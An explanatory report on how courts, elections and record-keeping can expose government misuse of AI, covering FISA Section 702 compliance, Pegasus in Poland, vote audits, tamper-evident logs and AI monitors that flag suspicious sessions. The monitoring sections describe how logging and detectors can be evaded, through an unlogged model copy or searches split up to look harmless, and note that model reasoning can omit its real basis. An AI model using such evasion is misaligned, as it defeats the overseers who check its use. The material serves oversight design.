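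Because the government conceded, no official had to explain at trial how the scheme began. After the 2022 election, a new government appointed a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel evidence. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging was probably unlawful. The proposal that went to ministers left the warning out. This evidence helped victims reopen their compensation claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

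### *AAUP v. Rubio*: evidence about how officials chose people

In 2025 the Trump administration began arresting and trying to deport foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued that March. They did not face the obstacle that defeated Amnesty, because the arrests were public and frightened foreign members of both groups into silence. The case went to a nine-day trial four months later, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs.

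The trial revealed how officials had selected people. Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at ICE, testified that his office had set up a special team to look into student protesters. The team received more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel. The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports on individuals, which went to the State Department. Reporters had suspected a link with the website, but only sworn testimony established it.

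Hatch described people doing this work, and the case does not prove that AI selected anybody. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, but the ruling did not depend on that report. If officials had used such a tool, lawyers could have asked about it in the same way, by demanding its list of names and questioning whoever wrote its instructions.

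Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that senior officials had targeted a few pro-Palestinian foreigners for deportation to silence the rest, rather than trying to deport them all. The Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests* reports that the administration's defence relies on a 1952 law that allows the deportation of foreigners whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy.

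On 22 January 2026 Young ordered officials to stop arresting and deporting members of the two associations for their advocacy, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. Both sides appealed, and they were still filing briefs in August. A supporting brief published by the ACLU of Maine (2026) argues for a broad injunction, partly because people have a right to keep their association memberships private. An order that covers only members may force a scholar to reveal her membership before it can protect her. No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

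### A court that relies on the government's own reports

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of federal judges who meet in private, examines secret American surveillance without waiting for anyone to sue. Each year under Section 702, the judges reviewed the agencies' rules for choosing targets and searching the data, and considered whether the agencies were likely to follow them, but they did not approve individual targets.

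The judges have no investigators, so they learn of breaches mainly from the Justice Department, which checks samples of searches and files a notice when it finds a violation. The judges can then demand further reports, and they sometimes appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government's position.

Their published opinions have revealed conduct much like the analyst's. A ruling declassified in October 2019 showed that the FBI searched this data for Americans more than any other agency did, as The Intercept (2019) reported. In March 2017 the FBI had run more than 70,000 searches connected with security checks on people who needed access to its buildings, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, and the public learned of them two and a half years later. An opinion released in 2023 described a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst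 who ran it said foreign agents were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a connection to foreign influence to justify the search.

The latest available opinion dates from 18 March 2025, and the government released it that September. In this *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) reported large improvements. Justice Department reviewers had checked 19,364 FBI searches across 17 field divisions and found that 171 (0.9 per cent) broke the rule on when agents may search, but in one division 46 of 396 searches (11.6 per cent) broke it.

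More seriously, some searches were missing from these figures. A filter in an FBI system let agents pick a person from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target, then read that person's messages. The FBI had treated this as sorting the results of an earlier search. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that each selection was a new search and should have followed the rules. The department had no data to show whether past selections had complied. The FBI switched the filter off.

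The court's information can also arrive late. If the NSA discovers that a target is an American or is inside the United States, it must stop collecting and report the mistake to the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office within five business days. After the agency moved to new reporting software in August 2024, late reports rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next. The government thought the change had slowed reporting but had not caused more surveillance errors.

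The judge approved the programme for another year, but she found the government's explanation of one NSA search system inadequate and ordered a fuller one. She also required a prompt report if the NSA stopped having a human analyst review Section 702 information before sending it out. The court would therefore learn if the agency handed this review to AI, provided the agency obeyed the order.

A newer opinion, dated 17 March 2026, appears to still be secret. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* recounts press reports that the court again objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the opinion or publish a summary, but Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores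 Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline had passed without a release. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the opinion in October.

Supporters of Section 702 point to evidence that the reforms are working. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a study by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The staff found that the FBI followed the search rules 98.5 per cent of the time, and that its searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The post adds that the FBI now has to record uses of the filter as searches. Jake Laperruque replies, in an article republished by Homeland Security News Wire as *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, that the audits and the yearly count both missed searches that weren't logged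 as searches.

Both can be right, because agents may have become much more careful about the searches they record, and a compliance rate doesn't cover unrecorded searches. Caputo's proposal that judges defer to audited AI has the same weakness.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until March 2027 under the FISA court's existing approval. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Judges would then have more control over who becomes a target, but they would still depend on the government's account of how it used the data.

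### When an agency does not comply

A court can declare a practice unlawful, order it to stop, exclude evidence or award compensation, but these remedies depend on the agency obeying. Hendrix reports that in late January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota, ruling on one man's detention, listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. Nothing indicates that the violations involved AI, but they suggest that an order about an AI system could be easy to ignore, since compliance is harder to monitor than whether a detainee has been released.

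Agencies can also resist orders to disclose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sued the FBI for 28 pages about the bureau's Section 702 violations. A judge said several weeks were enough to process them and set a deadline of 10 April 2026. Cato says the FBI missed it.

A judge can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them until they comply. But judges rely on the US Marshals Service to make arrests, and the marshals belong to the Justice Department, whose head the president can dismiss. The surveillance court can apply pressure without the marshals by refusing to approve a programme that the government wants to continue. In March 2026 it reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters, but it still authorised another year of collection.

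## How can an election expose misuse?

Judges depend on the executive to enforce their orders, but voters can replace the president or give his opponents control of Congress. After an election, a new interior minister could ask for the log of an analyst's search for the previous minister's critics.

Elections can expose misuse in four ways. A change of power gives the winners the government's files, or at least the power to subpoena them. The campaign gives rivals a reason to look for misuse before the vote. An independent count can show that officials falsified the result. And if a ruler cancels an election or openly rigs it, everyone sees this at once, which helps them act together. A false count or a cancelled vote shows that someone is trying to keep power unlawfully, though it may reveal nothing about a secret AI system.

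### Poland opens its files

The Law and Justice party governed Poland for eight years until it lost its majority in October 2023. By then, outsiders knew that its government had used the phone spyware Pegasus. In December 2021, Citizen Lab had found traces of it on the phones of three government critics. One was Krzysztof Brejza, whose phone someone had hacked repeatedly while he ran the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. State television had broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The opposition-controlled Senate held an inquiry but could not force officials to testify. Nobody outside the government knew how many people it had targeted.

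Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023. Four months later Adam Bodnar, its justice minister and prosecutor general, told parliament that three agencies had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number of targets rose from six in 2017 to 162 in 2021, then fell to nine in 2022.

These are numbers of targets, many of whom may have been legitimate suspects in terrorism, spying or organised crime cases. To find the abuses, someone has to read the reasons the agencies gave for each operation, as Glenn Fine's team did with the FBI's letters.

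The lower house set up a committee of inquiry in January 2024. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, told it that the surveillance was lawful and that nearly all the targets were suspected criminals. His party also argued that judges had approved the operations and that the inquiry was political theatre. Critics replied that the agencies had not told the judges which tool they would use. Pegasus can copy years of old messages as well as intercept new ones, so if the critics are right, the judges' approval is weak evidence that the surveillance was proportionate.

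In September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the former majority had chosen, ruled the committee unconstitutional, but the committee carried on. Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, refused to appear until police brought him to a hearing a year later, where he defended the purchase. Prosecutors charged his former deputy, Michał Woś, over the use of 25 million zlotys from a fund for crime victims to buy the spyware. Woś denies wrongdoing. By the end of 2025 the inquiry had produced much public testimony, but no court had convicted anyone of misusing Pegasus. The new government could count the targets within months because it had the files, but proving who had abused the system took much longer.

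### The American midterms of 2026

Democrats won both chambers of the U.S. Congress in the November 2026 elections, but they will not automatically get federal agencies' files, because Donald Trump remains president and his appointees still run the agencies.

Democrats will have 260 seats in the House of Representatives and Republicans 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Yoon reports in *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory* that the other two seats depend on run-offs in Louisiana on 12 December. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, a figure that Outlook India says includes two independents who sit with them.

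Democrats take control of the House committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The National Law Review explains that the House will then adopt its rules, and each standing committee will submit a plan for its investigations. Under the current rules, the chairs of the Oversight and Judiciary committees need only consult the senior Republican before issuing subpoenas. Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin, who wrote to Trump about his use of chatbots, are likely to become the chairs.

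Democrats have already told the Department of Homeland Security to keep its records. On 4 November, the day after the election, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary. He demanded a written assurance by 11 November that the department would not destroy or alter records, and answers to all his earlier requests by 2 December (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that an employee who deliberately destroys federal records can go to prison for up to three years.

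Garcia sent similar notices to 13 people, including members of Trump's family, Vice President JD Vance and several current and former officials. KIOS's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) lists the notices' subjects as the Trump family's finances, corporate corruption, misconduct at Homeland Security and the Epstein files. On 9 November Will Scharf, the White House counsel, had warned Garcia that Democrats' investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Legal experts widely rejected this, citing Congress's power to oversee the executive.

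Both parties send preservation notices, which are requests to keep records. A notice is not a subpoena, and it doesn't show that the recipient did anything wrong. In August 2022, three months before a midterm election, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee asked the National Archives to keep documents about the FBI's search of Trump's Florida home, as Axios' *Another GOP panel primes Mar-a-Lago probe* (2022) reported. Agencies must keep their records anyway, but an official who deletes a file after receiving a notice will find it harder to call the deletion an accident.

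Some of the planned inquiries concern AI, and the one closest to misuse is about surveillance by Homeland Security and its contractors. Delia Ramirez, a Democrat who wants to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, told Mullin on 18 November that this was one of her priorities and that his department had ignored ten of her earlier inquiries. A week later, she and other House Democrats wrote to 12 suppliers, including Palantir, Clearview and NEC, the company behind Mobile Fortify. According to Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors*, they asked for details of contracts since Trump returned to office, how the companies handle personal data, and whether confidentiality agreements hide their work. With subpoenas, Democrats could compare the suppliers' records with the department's and look for gaps. IBTimes UK's *Palantir,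 Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* cautions that the letters do not establish that any of the companies unlawfully monitored protests.

The new Congress also inherits Raskin and Garcia's unresolved request for Trump's chatbot records. MeriTalk adds that they asked about any earlier incidents in which White House staff improperly disclosed information through a chatbot or failed to keep official records. *The Table Is Set* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists government use of AI and surveillance technology among the likely subjects of investigation.

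AI may still get less attention than other subjects. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* compiled a list of priorities from conversations with Democratic committee staff, and AI is not one of its headings. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track what legislators say they will investigate, and the statements they collected from 22 and 23 November are about Nvidia, the chip company. That dispute concerns exports and the reinstatement of its chief executive, not how officials use AI.

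### Why rivals investigate during a campaign

Raskin and Garcia sent their chatbot letter six days before the election. The timing may help explain why the letter mixed their questions with more speculative claims, but it does not make the questions unreasonable. A campaign gives the opposition money, researchers and an audience. Unhappy officials may also be more willing to talk to someone who could soon be in charge. In Australia, Labor promised the royal commission into Robodebt before it won the 2022 election.

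Rivals also have reasons to exaggerate, and voters may discount what they say even when it is true. In June 1972, burglars working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. By October, newspapers had reported links between the burglary and the campaign. Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, raised them repeatedly, but Nixon won 49 of 50 states. The evidence that forced him to resign in 1974 came mostly from courts, prosecutors and congressional committees after the election.

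Officials also have the most to gain from spying on opponents during a campaign. Brejza's party lost the 2019 election, and voters learned only two years later that his phone had been hacked.

### How Venezuela's opposition counted the votes

If officials falsify an election, outsiders can sometimes prove it without seeing secret files. Venezuela's opposition did this after the presidential election of 28 July 2024, in which Nicolás Maduro faced Edmundo González. There is no sign that AI played a part in the fraud.

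Venezuelans vote on electronic machines that print a paper receipt, which the voter checks and puts in a box. When voting ends, each machine prints a tally sheet with its totals, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition had recruited witnesses across the country, who collected the sheets, sometimes despite attempts to turn them away. Volunteers then scanned the sheets.

That night the electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 51.2 per cent to González's 44.2, based on 80 per cent of the results. It did not publish totals for each machine, which anyone could have compared with the sheets. Within days the opposition had posted online the sheets from more than 80 per cent of the machines. On these, González had about 67 per cent and Maduro about 30. González led by about 4 million votes, and the missing machines probably held little more than 2 million, so Maduro would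 have lost even if all of those votes had been for him.

The government said the sheets were forgeries. But a panel of United Nations experts examined a sample and found that it had the security features of genuine sheets. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election at the council's invitation, also concluded that González had won.

The official figures were suspicious too. The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 of 10,058,774 votes, the closest whole number to 51.2 per cent of the total. González's count was also the closest whole number to 44.2 per cent. In elections of this size, genuine counts for both candidates would match one-decimal percentages this closely only about once in 100 million times. Someone probably chose the percentages first and calculated the votes from them. An official who had received only rounded percentages could have done this innocently,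 so the tally sheets are much better evidence.

Security forces arrested around 2,000 people after protests over the result. González went into exile in Spain that September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. The opposition had proved the fraud within days but could not remove Maduro from office.

### Checking a count by hand

The tally sheets could show that the council had misreported the machines' totals, but not whether each machine had recorded its votes correctly. To check that, someone has to compare each machine's totals with the paper records of individual votes.

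A *risk-limiting audit* does this with a random sample of ballots. Its risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. At a limit of 5 per cent, if the announced winner really lost, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count, which corrects the result. A common version works as follows for a two-candidate race in which officials announced a result of 55 to 45 per cent:

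1. Officials list where every ballot is stored and draw ballots at random.
2. They start with a score of 1. Each ballot for the announced winner multiplies the score by 1.10 (55/50), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.90 (45/50).
3. They stop if the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a 5 per cent limit. If it does not get there, they count every ballot by hand.

If the race was really a tie, or the announced winner lost, the score reaches 20 at most one time in 20. If the announced result is right, the logarithm of the score rises by about m²/2 per ballot on average, where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. It has to rise to ln(1/α), so the audit needs roughly this many ballots:

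n ≈ 2 ln(1/α)/m²

| Margin | Approximate sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |
| 0.1 points | 6 million |

These figures are averages, and an unlucky sample can require checking more ballots. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of the ballots, so 600 ballots can be enough to check a 10-point margin in a whole country.

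A very close race needs a full count. In November 2026, the Democrat Jake Johnson led in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District by 324 votes out of about 325,000, or 0.1 percentage points. For a margin that small, the formula gives a sample far larger than the number of ballots cast. Officials instead recounted every ballot by hand at the request of Brad Finstad, the Republican incumbent. FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* reports that Johnson gained 89 votes and Finstad 96, which cut the lead to 317. Finstad challenged 103 ballots, too few to change the outcome. Both campaigns could watch the recount, which confirmed that the original count was very nearly right.

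A recount can expose tampering only if there are paper ballots. If a machine stores votes only in its memory, a recount reads that same memory, so it repeats any changes made by a hacker or by an official using an AI tool that writes malicious code. Software cannot change marks on paper that is already in a sealed box, but officials still have to guard the boxes, and voters have to check any ballot that a machine prints for them. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers described in 2020, machines changed one choice on every printed ballot, and without prompting, only about 7 per cent of voters reported the error. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem.

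### When a ruler cancels the vote

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explains in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) why a ruler who could stay in power by force might hold elections and accept defeat. He argues that elections help citizens coordinate against the ruler.

In Fearon's model, each citizen has only a partial view of how well the ruler governs. One has lost a business to a corrupt official, while another's street has just been repaved. A rebellion succeeds only if enough people join, and anyone who joins a failed one suffers for it. An angry citizen therefore has to guess how many others are angry too. If they all guess too low, they stay at home even when most want the ruler gone. The ruler can then govern badly with little risk of a rebellion.

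An electoral calendar gives citizens a shared signal because everyone knows when the vote is due and knows that everyone else knows it. If the ruler cancels the election or rigs it blatantly, citizens all see the breach at once, and each can expect others to protest. Fear of such protests can persuade the ruler to hold the election. The result then shows how many people privately oppose him, so his opponents know their numbers if he loses and refuses to leave.

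A cancelled election could expose a seizure of power even if the AI used in it stayed secret. If a faction of officers quietly took command of a drone fleet, people outside the ministry might not know, but they would notice if the faction then called off the election.

Fearon identifies two weaknesses in this mechanism. A faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing. Subtle fraud may also leave people unsure whether the ruler cheated, so they get no clear signal to protest. Fearon finds that a ruler is more likely to commit to fair elections where independent organisations can observe and announce how unhappy people are. Venezuela's tally sheets played a similar role by letting everyone see the numbers behind a disputed claim.

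In Serbia, opposition activists also collected results from polling stations after the September 2000 election, and used them to dispute the official claim that Slobodan Milošević had forced a run-off. Miners went on strike, huge crowds filled Belgrade on 5 October, and most of the police did not stop them. Milošević resigned the next day. In Venezuela, the evidence of fraud was at least as strong, but the security forces stayed loyal. If the security forces were run by AI that obeyed one person, Venezuela's outcome would be more likely than Serbia's.

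A ruler can also make a delayed election a less clear sign of misuse by giving a plausible reason for the delay. Ukraine has postponed its national elections since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 because its law forbids them under martial law, and in polls most Ukrainians have supported waiting. A faction planning to seize power might invent or provoke an emergency to justify a delay. Citizens would then have to judge whether the danger was real, perhaps when only the faction could see the relevant intelligence.

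### What an election can miss

Election dates have nothing to do with when misuse happens. Poland's agencies started using Pegasus spyware in 2017, but the public did not learn how many people they had targeted until more than six years and two parliamentary elections later.

Voters also have only one vote with which to judge a government on every issue. In the American midterms, about six in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that they were very concerned about grocery prices, and more than half considered government corruption crucial to their vote for Congress, Outlook India reports. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That could reflect worries about jobs or electricity bills, so it doesn't show what voters think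 of how officials use AI. A government can win or lose an election because of food prices, whether or not it has misused AI.

Officials who expect to lose office may destroy evidence before they leave. In May 2019, days before Austria's parliament removed Chancellor Sebastian Kurz, one of his staff took five hard drives from the chancellery to a shredding company and gave a false name. He watched the company shred them and took the pieces away. The public found out because he didn't pay the bill of about €76, and the company's staff recognised him on television. Kurz's party called it a routine disposal of printer drives, which nobody can now check. Officials could destroy AI usage logs just as easily unless someone outside the ministry had a copy.

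The winners may also want to keep the system. As a senator, Barack Obama criticised George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance, but after becoming president in 2009 he continued the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records, which had started under Bush. He considered it lawful and useful. Voters changed the party in the White House and later re-elected Obama without knowing that the programme existed. Tusk's government had less reason to protect Pegasus, because Poland had reportedly lost its licence to use the spyware before he took office.

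## What records would let overseers check how the AI was used?

If an analyst uses an interior ministry's AI system to search for the minister's critics, a later minister who asks for the log of that search will get only what the ministry chose to record at the time. A log with just the analyst's name and the hour would show that he used the system, but not that he was looking for critics.

### What a usage log should contain

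The table sets out a useful log entry for that search, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the analyst's search | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | His own login, his role and the time | Whether he was on duty and using his own account |
| Legal authority | Terrorism case 114 | Whether the case exists and covers these people |
| Request | His exact words, the model's version and its standing instructions | Whether the request fits the case |
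| Data touched | Travel and phone records of 212 people | Whether any of them belong to the case |
| Action | A list of 212 names, emailed to the minister's aide | Who received the result |
| Approval | None | Whether a second person should have agreed |

An analyst can enter a false case number in a log of AI use, so the log is most useful when a reviewer can compare it with files the analyst does not control. Justice Department reviewers made a similar comparison when they checked an FBI analyst's stated reason for a search for campaign donors against the search terms.

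The standing instructions are the text an administrator gives the model before any user types anything. If the administrator uses them to make the model rank government critics higher, the results can be biased even when every analyst's request looks innocent. A reviewer can also use the version number to link a sudden change in the results to an update. Caputo, who proposed a dossier on each AI system, also wants a rule for deciding when an update changes a system so much that the agency must go through a new legal process before using it.

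The records needed depend on the kind of AI. *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, a proposal from the trade publication OrangeSlices AI, would have agencies keep whole sessions for chatbots, but code, training data and test results for models that score people for risk. An AI agent may take thousands of steps after a single instruction, so its log would have to include every step that reads data or acts on something.

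Inspectors need to see whole log entries because they have to compare requests with case files, but few other people do. A court could order the release of the entries that concern a particular lawsuit or warrant. A security-cleared committee could receive totals for each legal authority and a sample of entries with the names hidden, and ask for the rest if something looked wrong. The public could see yearly totals and the dates of model updates. The system should also record each time someone reads the log, because officials could otherwise browse it unnoticed to find out whom the ministry is watching.

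### What US agencies have to keep

Current records guidance does not require American agencies to keep anything this detailed. The Federal Records Act requires them to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains how this applies to AI. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether the agency relies on it for a decision, circulates it or saves it in an agency system for official use. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

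The guidance treats logs, which it calls audit trails, the same way. In its example, an agency keeps a trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The trail becomes a record if, for instance, the security department suspects an employee and captures his part of it for an investigation, but not merely because the agency has kept it. Agencies can delete non-records without approval from the National Archives, so a log may gain legal protection only after somebody has become suspicious.

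Even prompts and answers that count as records may not last long. A record is "transitory" if an agency needs it for less than 180 days and does not need it to meet a legal or financial obligation. The agency can destroy it as soon as it has no further use for it. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later document, and the agency can destroy it once that document exists. An official might therefore keep a memo recommending tax audits but lawfully delete the prompts that produced the list of names.

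Information that remains only on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is not necessarily a record. If the company doesn't keep it either, there may be no copy.

One argument for this approach is that an agency that had to archive every abandoned query would have trouble finding its important records. The memo also lets agencies keep more than it requires. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) notes that the memo rejects a single approach for all agencies. But this means each agency decides what counts as a record, which FedScoop describes as a gray area open to many interpretations. An official might argue that a search he ran as a private favour was not official business and so created no federal record.

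The U.S. Army (2025) had already issued stricter guidance. It made the owners of the Army's AI systems responsible for capturing records and covered all user interactions, including prompts. The Army also warned that these systems could help people get around records rules and freedom of information law on a large scale.

Forethought proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and designate them as federal records. Agencies could then delete them only on an approved schedule, and employees who destroyed them early could be prosecuted. The logs would have to be kept for many years. Poland's agencies began using Pegasus more than six years before a new government opened the files, so logs kept for only two years would have been useless there. The proposal would not cover the president's own chatbot conversations, which come under a different law.

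### How to make deletion visible

A rule against deleting logs may not deter someone who is already breaking the law. A tamper-evident log makes deletion easier to detect. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint.

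The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints in this invented example have four characters, although real ones are usually much longer.

| Entry | What it records | Input to the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, phone records, case 87 | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:40, the minister's critics, case 114 | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b903 |
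| 3 | 10:15, travel records, case 52 | Entry 3 and b903 | 4af6 |

At 10:20 the ministry sends the latest fingerprint, 4af6, to a court. That night an administrator deletes entry 2 as a favour to the minister's aide. Entry 3 now follows entry 1, so he recalculates entry 3's fingerprint using entry 1's, 7c1e, and gets d258. An inspector who later asks the court for its copy will see that 4af6 doesn't match d258. Changing a single word of entry 2 would also have caused a mismatch.

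If nobody outside the ministry held the fingerprint 4af6, the administrator could recalculate every fingerprint after the deleted entry and the log would look intact. Surety, an American company that time-stamps documents, addressed this problem from 1995 by printing a fingerprint each week in the small ads of the *New York Times*, since nobody could alter every copy of a newspaper. A government could publish its fingerprints too if its software mixed in some random characters, because the fingerprints would then reveal nothing useful about the entries.

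If a single institution holds the fingerprints, it should be one the executive cannot control. In the United States, a court or an office of Congress would be safer than an independent agency. Caputo describes how the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress can no longer protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president.

The ministry also has to send fingerprints often, because if someone deletes an entry before the next fingerprint goes out, there will be no mismatch. A mismatch proves only that somebody changed the log, so the inspector needs a backup to find out what the missing entry contained.

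This method cannot expose an action that nobody logged. If the analyst had used a second copy of the model with logging switched off, the chain would contain only the other two searches and every fingerprint would match. The FBI's filter for reading Americans' messages caused a similar gap because the bureau did not count each use of it as a search.

An agency can make unlogged use of its AI harder by having its databases answer only requests that come with a log entry, and by keeping a separate log at each database so that someone outside the agency can compare the two. Unexplained computing time could also point to unlogged use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing an AI task used, or that someone had deployed a model. These mechanisms are meant mainly to help governments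 and auditors check on AI developers. A government under examination would have the chips in its own buildings and the resources to tamper with them, and the paper lists protection against state-level attackers as an unsolved problem.

### Checking secret orders without reading them

A fingerprint lets an outsider check that a record has not changed, but not whether the surveillance it describes was authorised. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme that would let the public check this while the details stay secret. The scheme covers US court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016. Judges usually seal the orders so that suspects don't find out, and often forget to unseal them.

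The scheme uses two tools from cryptography. A *commitment* is like a sealed envelope that everybody can see. It hides a document's contents, but its creator can later open it and prove that the document is the original. Here, the commitment is a hash of the document combined with a long random string. Without that string, a suspect could hash his own email address and look for a match. A *zero-knowledge argument* lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning why it is true. For example, it can show that two commitments contain the same email address without disclosing the address.

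The process works as follows:

1. A judge signs an order. She posts a commitment to it, and the date when the seal expires, on a public ledger that nobody can edit.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request, with an argument that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment before it supplies the data. It then posts a commitment to its reply and an argument that it sent only what the order covered.
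4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and compare it with the judge's commitment.

The public can check each argument as it appears. If the link between a request and a particular judge is sensitive, the agency can prove that its request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in. Under their scheme, her requests would not have matched any genuine order on the ledger.

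Judges could also publish statistics without revealing their individual figures. A judge who had issued seven orders would split that number into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven, and send one to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts' computers would combine the numbers from all the judges and publish only the national total. No appeals court could work out any judge's figure unless all 12 conspired.

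The calculations are fast enough for real use. In the researchers' tests, creating an argument took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking one took well under a second. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the appeals courts had received them. But these tests were simulations on a single computer, and the statistics used randomly generated figures.

The scheme also assumes that judges record their orders honestly and that the agency and the company watch each other. If the agency and the company conspire, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree, and the public will not notice. This is a serious problem for government AI, because an interior ministry that runs its own model on its own data acts as both the agency and the company. For the scheme to work, some other institution would have to control access to the phone records.

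The authorisation must also be specific. The analyst could probably prove that a search for the minister's critics was covered if a judge had approved searches for "threats to public order", but not if the order named one terrorism suspect.

### Using software to look for misuse

A large agency would produce far more log entries than people could read. Forethought therefore suggests that other AI systems scan the records and flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or a congressional committee. These systems could also read the reasoning that many AI models write down as they work. This reasoning is useful evidence, though it can leave out what determined the answer.

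Misuse is probably rare, which makes it difficult to flag even with a very good detector. Suppose staff hold 1,000,000 sessions with an AI system in a year, and ten of those sessions are misuse. The detector catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent sessions. Human reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Misuses remaining | Innocent sessions remaining | Share that is misuse |
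|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | About 8 | About 10 | About 45% |

An inspector who accused everyone the detector flagged would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The second review leaves her with about 18 cases, nearly half of them real. If each review takes 15 minutes, the whole task needs about 250 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. Reading 1,000 sessions at random would take just as long and almost certainly miss all ten real cases.

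If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the detector would send reviewers about 10,000 innocent sessions. An agency will struggle to measure either rate in advance because it has few confirmed cases of misuse to test the detector on. The second review also has to be independent. If the reviewers rely on a similar AI model to summarise each session, that model may make the same mistakes as the detector.

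Officials can also adapt to avoid detection. The analyst could split his search into ten that each look harmless, so the software has to examine a user's sessions together. Inspectors should also read a small random sample of unflagged sessions to get some idea of what the detector misses.

Flags are useful only if they reach someone independent. If only the officials giving the orders can read Claude Gov's risk scores, they could use the scores to make their requests less conspicuous. Eighteen cases a year is few enough to send directly to a court or a committee's staff.

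### Should the AI refuse or report?

The aide has the list by the time a reviewer reads the flag. A model that refused the analyst's request could have prevented this. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for only within those legal limits.

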